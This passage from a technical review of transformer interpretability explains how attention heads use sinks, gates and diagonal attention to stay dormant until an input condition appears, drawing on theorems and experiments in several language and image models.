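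Dunefsky and colleagues also tested text containing several random strings of equal length, where the model has to infer the target length, as it does with line width. The model stores each string's length at its closing mark. In two of the three heads, the query for a position best matches the key for a string of that length, while the third is skewed towards longer strings. The query-key similarities also show the ringing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The three heads share a single set of keys and values, so differences in where they attend must come from their queries.

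Two of the three authors, Gurnee and Ameisen, also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication, but it extends the mechanism well beyond line breaks. The researchers searched ordinary text for places where the layer's output resembled its output near the end of a sentence. They found the last tokens of tweets quoted in news articles, of 64-character hashes and of padded cells in text tables.

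## Heads that stay off until a trigger appears

Many heads in large models add almost nothing to the residual stream on most inputs, and contribute only when a particular token, a repetition or a certain kind of document appears. By contrast, the heads that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku contribute on every line of wrapped text. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even while it is off, so it usually attends to a sink, as the bracket model's second head does when a list is flat.

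### The off state

In most language models, the sink is the first token of the text, often a special start token. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.97. At full weight, the sink would contribute a vector of length 0.05, and any other token would contribute a vector of length 1. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.08. If a trigger moves all the weight to an ordinary token, the length rises to 1.

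A sink turns a head off only if its value vector is close to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these no-op sinks from broadcast sinks, which have values of ordinary size. A broadcast sink adds much the same vector to every position that attends to it. (The line break that Claude's counting heads use also carries information.) The paper reports both kinds in DINOv2-G, a large image model. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while broadcast sinks occurred mostly in deeper layers.

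No-op sinks and broadcast sinks look alike in an attention plot, so the researchers changed the sinks' values in trained image models. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly affected the final representations, but giving it an ordinary token's value disrupted them. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did affect the final representations.

First-token sinks in language models seem to be mostly no-ops. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the first token's value vector in several models with ordinary attention and found that its length was close to zero. Setting the vector to exactly zero reduced the models' performance very little.

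### Active and dormant heads

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active on tokens where it adds substantially to the residual stream, and dormant where it adds very little. They first studied this in a transformer with one head and one MLP, trained on strings drawn from 64 characters. Three of these characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. The character after a trigger is a copy of the one before it, so "he" is followed by "h". After any other character, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and are taken from the text of Shakespeare.

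The MLP can handle the random part of the task, which requires only the current character, but copying also requires the previous character, which only the head can supply. In the trained model, the head attends to the previous character at the three triggers and to the start token everywhere else. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the model predicted copies worse than random guessing, but its other predictions stayed the same. Zeroing the MLP instead ruined the other predictions but left copying much better than chance.

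The head switches cleanly between off and on, but it has no threshold in the usual sense, because the characters don't lie on a scale. Each character has its own learned embedding, and the head's QK circuit only has to treat three of these embeddings differently from the rest.

Guo and colleagues also analysed how such a sink develops in training. In their simplified model, the start token has a score of α and the M other tokens each have a score of zero. At a position without a trigger, the start token's weight is therefore sigmoid(α − ln M), the same form as for the first symbol in Chiang and Cholak's task.

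If the start token's value is small, moving attention weight to it reduces the unwanted output, so training raises α. Once the start token has most of the weight, training shrinks its value further. In theory, α grows as half the logarithm of training time, so a hundredfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to α. In the full toy model, predictions were nearly perfect at about 1,000 steps, but the sink kept strengthening long afterwards, so a sink can be stronger than the task appears to require.

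Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, a language model from 2023, is dormant on samples from Wikipedia, where it attends mostly to the first token. It is active on samples from GitHub, a site for sharing code, where it spreads its attention in varied patterns. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on GitHub text and had little effect on Wikipedia text.

They chose this head because its condition was easy to describe, and report that many others also depend on context, some in less obvious ways. But code differs from encyclopedia prose in indentation, punctuation, vocabulary and repetition, and the head could respond to any of these. Two contrasting kinds of input don't establish a step, as with the pair of African countries in Luger and colleagues' example. A researcher could test for one by gradually replacing the code in a file with prose, or by removing only the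 indentation. Even if a step appeared, layers before the sixteenth could already have classified the text as code.

### Why softmax requires a sink

The toy model and the Llama head both use a sink to stay off. A different training run might have produced another solution, but Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that for one simple task, softmax transformers must use a sink.

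Every input starts with a start token and contains one trigger at a random later position. Each token is a vector with three indicator entries, which mark it as the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token. All tokens except the start token also have at least two entries of random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the vectors after the start token, up to and including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero.

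The theorem covers a model with one softmax head and no MLP. As the model's largest error approaches zero, the head's attention weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position without a trigger, except on a set of inputs whose probability can be made arbitrarily small.

The proof begins at the first position, where the head can attend only to the start token. The output there must be zero to within a permitted error η, so the start token's value can't be longer than η. At the second position, the head can also attend to the token there. If that token is ordinary, the output must again be zero to within η, and only the start token's value can cancel what the token writes. The token's weight times the length of its value is therefore at most 2η. Later in a text, extra tokens can only reduce the weight that a token gives itself, so an ordinary token can give itself substantial weight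 only if its value is tiny. A similar argument covers attention to earlier tokens.

Suppose an ordinary token's attention weight on itself is 0.1 and no error exceeds 0.001. Its value vector can then have length at most 0.02. But the same value matrix has to work when a trigger comes next, and the correct output then contains half of the ordinary token's vector, which has length at least 1. The trigger's own value can't supply this part of the output, because it can only add multiples of one fixed vector, whatever the other token's content. Since a token's value can't be nearly zero while the head is off and still carry the token's content when a trigger follows, the head has to move its attention away from ordinary tokens while it is off, and only the start token is left to receive it.

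ReLU attention avoids the conflict because its weights needn't sum to 1. In Ran-Milo's construction,

weight from position i on position k = ReLU(trigger indicator at i × non-start indicator at k) ÷ (i − 1)

Here, the non-start indicator is 1 for every token except the start token. At a position without a trigger, all the weights are zero, and so is the output. If the trigger is at position 5, the four tokens from position 2 to position 5 each get a weight of one quarter, which gives the required average. If the trigger indicator could take intermediate values, these weights would rise in proportion to it, and the response would be a hinge, like those of the MLP neurons in the subtraction model.

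Ran-Milo then trained models on sequences of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, the softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on the start token at every position except that one, with very little variation between sequences. A ReLU model with comparable accuracy put almost none there. Guo and colleagues had found the same contrast on their copying task, where a ReLU model learned both parts within 200 steps without forming a sink.

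For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head barely attended to the start token, while others formed strong sinks. The theorem also doesn't cover MLPs, which could remove some of a head's unwanted output in a full transformer.

### Cancellation and diagonal attention

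Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object that the step from short texts to long ones in Ran-Milo's proof assumes any two token vectors found together late in a text can also occur at positions 2 and 3. If the vectors include information about position, that may never happen.

Their own result allows for position. In their setting, the head must output zero at some tokens and copy an earlier token at others, and the start token's value is zero. Besides using the sink, a head could in principle stay off by attending to several tokens whose values cancel, or by letting a token attend to itself when its own value is zero. They rule out both under two conditions:

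- In every input, the token vectors are either linearly independent or all strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. A weighted average of such vectors can't be zero.
- The required outputs span as many dimensions as the inputs. The value matrix therefore can't discard any direction, and no token that the head may later have to copy has a value of zero.

The sink is then the only way to turn the head off completely. Súkeník and colleagues checked the first condition in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B on 256-token texts. In the middle layers, every other token's vector pointed away from the start token's, so a single plane separated the start token's vector from the rest. They report that the second condition also holds in trained models.

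Guo and colleagues' simplified training model lacks such conditions. It assumes that each character has occurred the same number of times at every position, so the other tokens always contribute the same total. The start token's value can then cancel that total, and the loss reaches its minimum at any sink strength. In real text the total varies, so one fixed value can't cancel it.

A head can also stop moving information between tokens while still producing a nonzero output. In diagonal attention, each token attends to itself, and the head writes a transformed copy of what is already at that position. Súkeník and colleagues call this a soft switch. They found that 6 per cent of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5 per cent in Gemma 7B place at least 40 per cent of their attention on the diagonal. In Llama, these heads make up more than a tenth of the non-sink heads,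 so sinks must dominate in over 94 per cent of all its heads by the same cut-off.

They explain the preference for sinks by the size of the weights that each pattern needs, since training usually penalises large weights. Take N tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let κ be the score lead that a head requires. The cost of its query-key matrix is then

sink: κ√N        diagonal: κN

With 100 tokens, the diagonal pattern's cost is ten times the sink pattern's. All the tokens can attend to the sink using one shared query direction, whereas diagonal attention has to match each token separately with itself. Súkeník and colleagues also trained single blocks to copy tokens with one pattern or the other. Beyond 100 tokens, the diagonal solution's cost grew almost in proportion to text length, while the sink solution's cost hardly grew.

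Diagonal attention still has an advantage when the head's output is useful to the model, because with an attention sink the MLP has to supply that update instead.

### A threshold that one head can learn

Ran-Milo's trigger and the characters in Guo and colleagues' task are either present or absent, but Fesser and colleagues' conditional damping task depends on a quantity that varies continuously. A one-layer attention model receives random vectors. If a vector's dot product with a fixed vector v* is above zero, the model should output zero. Otherwise, it should output the vector unchanged.

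Each response is correct for about half of the inputs, so a permanently inactive head can't solve the task. In all the tested runs, the model learned to use a sink whose value shrank towards zero, with no sign of cancellation among many tokens. The model's query-key matrix had one dominant direction, as expected from the paper's construction for this kind of switch. When the switch is open, the head has to attend to the token itself to reproduce the input, so it combines a sink with diagonal attention.

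The correct output jumps at a dot product of zero, but softmax can only approximate that jump. If the dot product has a standard deviation of 1 and the head's weight on the sink follows a sigmoid with a gain of 10, the weight is between 10 and 90 per cent for about 17 per cent of inputs. A gain of 50 reduces this share to 3.5 per cent.

Here the head itself computes the decision, since its only input is the raw vectors. But the task was designed to require a threshold, so success shows that a head can learn one, not how often language models do.

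### Induction heads on repeated text

Induction heads continue repeated sequences, so repetition is their obvious trigger. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator* (Li, 2026) compared these heads' behaviour on ordinary text and on repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B.

These heads attend mostly to the start token on ordinary passages of 128 tokens. Three of GPT-2's induction heads gave it between 0.79 and 0.97 of their attention weight. Li then gave the models a start token followed by a random sequence and an exact copy of that sequence. The heads kept attending to the start token during the first sequence. During the copy, they moved 0.84 to 0.93 of their weight to the matching place in the first sequence.

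Li also summarised each attention pattern with the Kreiss constant. This measures roughly how much applying the pattern repeatedly could temporarily amplify differences between tokens, once the part forced by causal masking is removed. A pure sink scores close to 1. In GPT-2, the induction heads scored 1.0–1.6 on ordinary text and 2.0–2.8 on repeated text. To check that more concentrated attention wasn't the only cause of this increase, Li shuffled each position's attention weights among the tokens it could attend to. The increase was larger in the original patterns than in the shuffled ones.

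Across all heads, the increase over the controls correlated with how strongly a head performs induction, at 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in Pythia. In Llama the correlation was only 0.18, so induction explains about 3 per cent of the variation between heads. Heads that attend to the previous token, which are active on both kinds of text, showed no such increase.

An induction head's own QK circuit helps determine whether the head switches on. In the standard account, an earlier head records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head's QK circuit compares that record with the current token. When nothing matches, the attention sink has the highest score. A random sequence followed by an exact copy is the easiest case, and it tests only two conditions, a match and no match. Ordinary text also contains partial repeats and words that occurred before in several different contexts.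 Varying the number of matching tokens before the current one would show whether attention shifts away from the sink gradually or in a step.

### How step-like the switch is on natural text

Much of the evidence on natural text consists of averages, which can't show whether a head stays off until a trigger appears. Fu and colleagues measure how active a head is by taking 1 minus its sink weight and averaging over all tokens. An average of 0.10 could come from a head that is fully on for one token in ten, or from one that is 10 per cent on for every token.

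A head's average sink weight limits how often the head can be on. If the average is 0.97, the head can be at least half on for no more than 6 per cent of tokens, because those tokens alone would account for the remaining 0.03. At an average of 0.79, the limit is 42 per cent. The three induction heads in GPT-2 must therefore be less than half on for at least 58 per cent of tokens in ordinary text, but their activity on those tokens could be any mixture of lower values.

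A histogram of a head's sink weight across individual tokens would be more informative. Two separate peaks would mean that intermediate states are rare, but they wouldn't establish a step, for the same reason as in the example of engine and weather reports.

It is also hard to decide which tokens to count as sinks. When Guo and colleagues gave OLMo-7B, an open language model, the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the full stops acted as sinks alongside the first token. In layer 24, these tokens together received 90 to 100 per cent of the attention, averaged over the heads, for most of training.

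A head that puts 0.50 of its attention weight on the first token and 0.45 on full stops looks half active if a researcher counts only the first-token weight as inactive, but its output may be close to zero. As full stops accumulate in a text, the weight on the first token could fall smoothly while the output stays near zero, so the head would appear to switch on gradually even though it never does.

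Measuring the length of the head's output avoids this problem, because tokens with near-zero values add little to it. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution measure identifies where the output comes from. For the code head in Llama 2, attention and ablation both show the contrast between the two kinds of text, which is stronger evidence than either alone.

### Learned sinks and gates

Newer models often have a separate component for the off state. Fu and colleagues relate these designs by rewriting the output of an ordinary head with a zero-value sink:

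output = (1 − sink weight) × weighted average of the other tokens' vectors

The weights in the average are rescaled to sum to 1. The first factor is a gate between 0 and 1. It equals sigmoid(S − s), where s is the sink's score and S is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. This extends the earlier formula for content against a sink to unequal scores.

GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, uses a learned number for each head in place of the sink token, as the bracket model does. Fu and colleagues put DeepSeek-V4 in the same group. Qwen3-Next and its successors Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gated attention, which leaves softmax unchanged and multiplies each head's output by a separate sigmoid.

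| Design | Gate | Effect of adding irrelevant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First token as sink | sigmoid(S − first token's score) | Opens the gate, unless the first token's score rises too |
| Learned sink | sigmoid(S − learned number) | Opens the gate |
| Gated attention | sigmoid(weighted sum of the residual stream at the current position) | No direct effect |

An explicit gate can therefore keep a fixed threshold in long texts, where a learned sink's threshold drifts. But the gate uses only information at the current position, so an induction head's gate can't depend on whether the current token has occurred before unless an earlier layer has already computed this. A head with a sink doesn't need that earlier computation, because it scores the earlier tokens itself and stays off when none scores high enough. Since an explicit gate's trigger has to be available in the residual stream, a step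 in the gate could easily come from an earlier component.

Fu and colleagues argue that using the first token as a sink also restricts the rest of the head. Queries have to stay close to the first token's key, while the other keys have to stay away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish between the other tokens. In their plots of models with learned sinks or gates, queries and keys are more spread out.

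Fu and colleagues computed the average gate of every head in LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which represent the three designs, and found that each model had some heads with high averages and many with very low ones. In smaller models they trained, the differences between heads widened early in training and then levelled off. A penalty on unequal use reduced these differences and improved performance in all three designs. Because the penalty acts on averages, it doesn't determine whether a head is slightly active everywhere or fully active on a few tokens.

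In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the no-op sinks they could detect but increased the number of broadcast sinks. One would expect this if a gate can replace a sink for turning a head off but not for distributing shared information.

### Other explanations of sinks

Researchers disagree about whether sinks exist mainly to turn heads off. According to Ran-Milo, Barbero and colleagues argued in a 2025 study that sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention averages information across tokens, and repeating this over many layers can make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. Attending to a sink limits the averaging. Barbero and colleagues also describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, so the two explanations can apply to the same model.

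Súkeník and colleagues tested part of the over-mixing account. They show that skip connections (which carry the residual stream past each layer) and a head's value and output matrices can in principle offset the mixing, but this rarely happened in the trained models they examined. When they replaced the heads' attention with a uniform pattern, tokens became considerably more similar to each other. So models seem to benefit from concentrated attention. But diagonal attention prevents mixing just as well, so over-mixing alone doesn't explain why models develop sinks instead. The reason may be that sinks are easier to implement.

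Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) give more weight to design and training in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, identifying the number of dimensions in each head and the distribution of context lengths in training as the main causes of sinks. They also conclude that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby tokens, and that a model can predict text equally well without sinks.

That conclusion is compatible with the necessity theorems, because they apply only if a softmax head has to output almost exactly zero until a trigger appears. Nobody has proved that predicting text requires such a head. A model without sinks could tolerate small unwanted outputs, correct them in later layers or use a different kind of attention.

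Sun and colleagues also studied massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the residual stream that often occur at the same tokens as sinks. By changing how a model normalises its activations, they could suppress the extreme values and keep the sinks. However, when Li clamped three of these entries in Llama-3-8B, the sink disappeared. The results may differ because an already trained model depends on the mechanism it learned, while a model with another design can learn to form sinks without it.

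If a sink only limits mixing, or is left over from training, we would not expect a head's attention to it to fall when a trigger appears. Induction heads do shift attention away from the sink at a trigger, which favours the switch account for them. Other heads may have no trigger. Fu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing more than a quarter of a model's heads preserved its accuracy. A head that stays on its sink across a wide range of texts could respond only to a rare input or could be unused, and the only way to tell would be to find an input that activates it.
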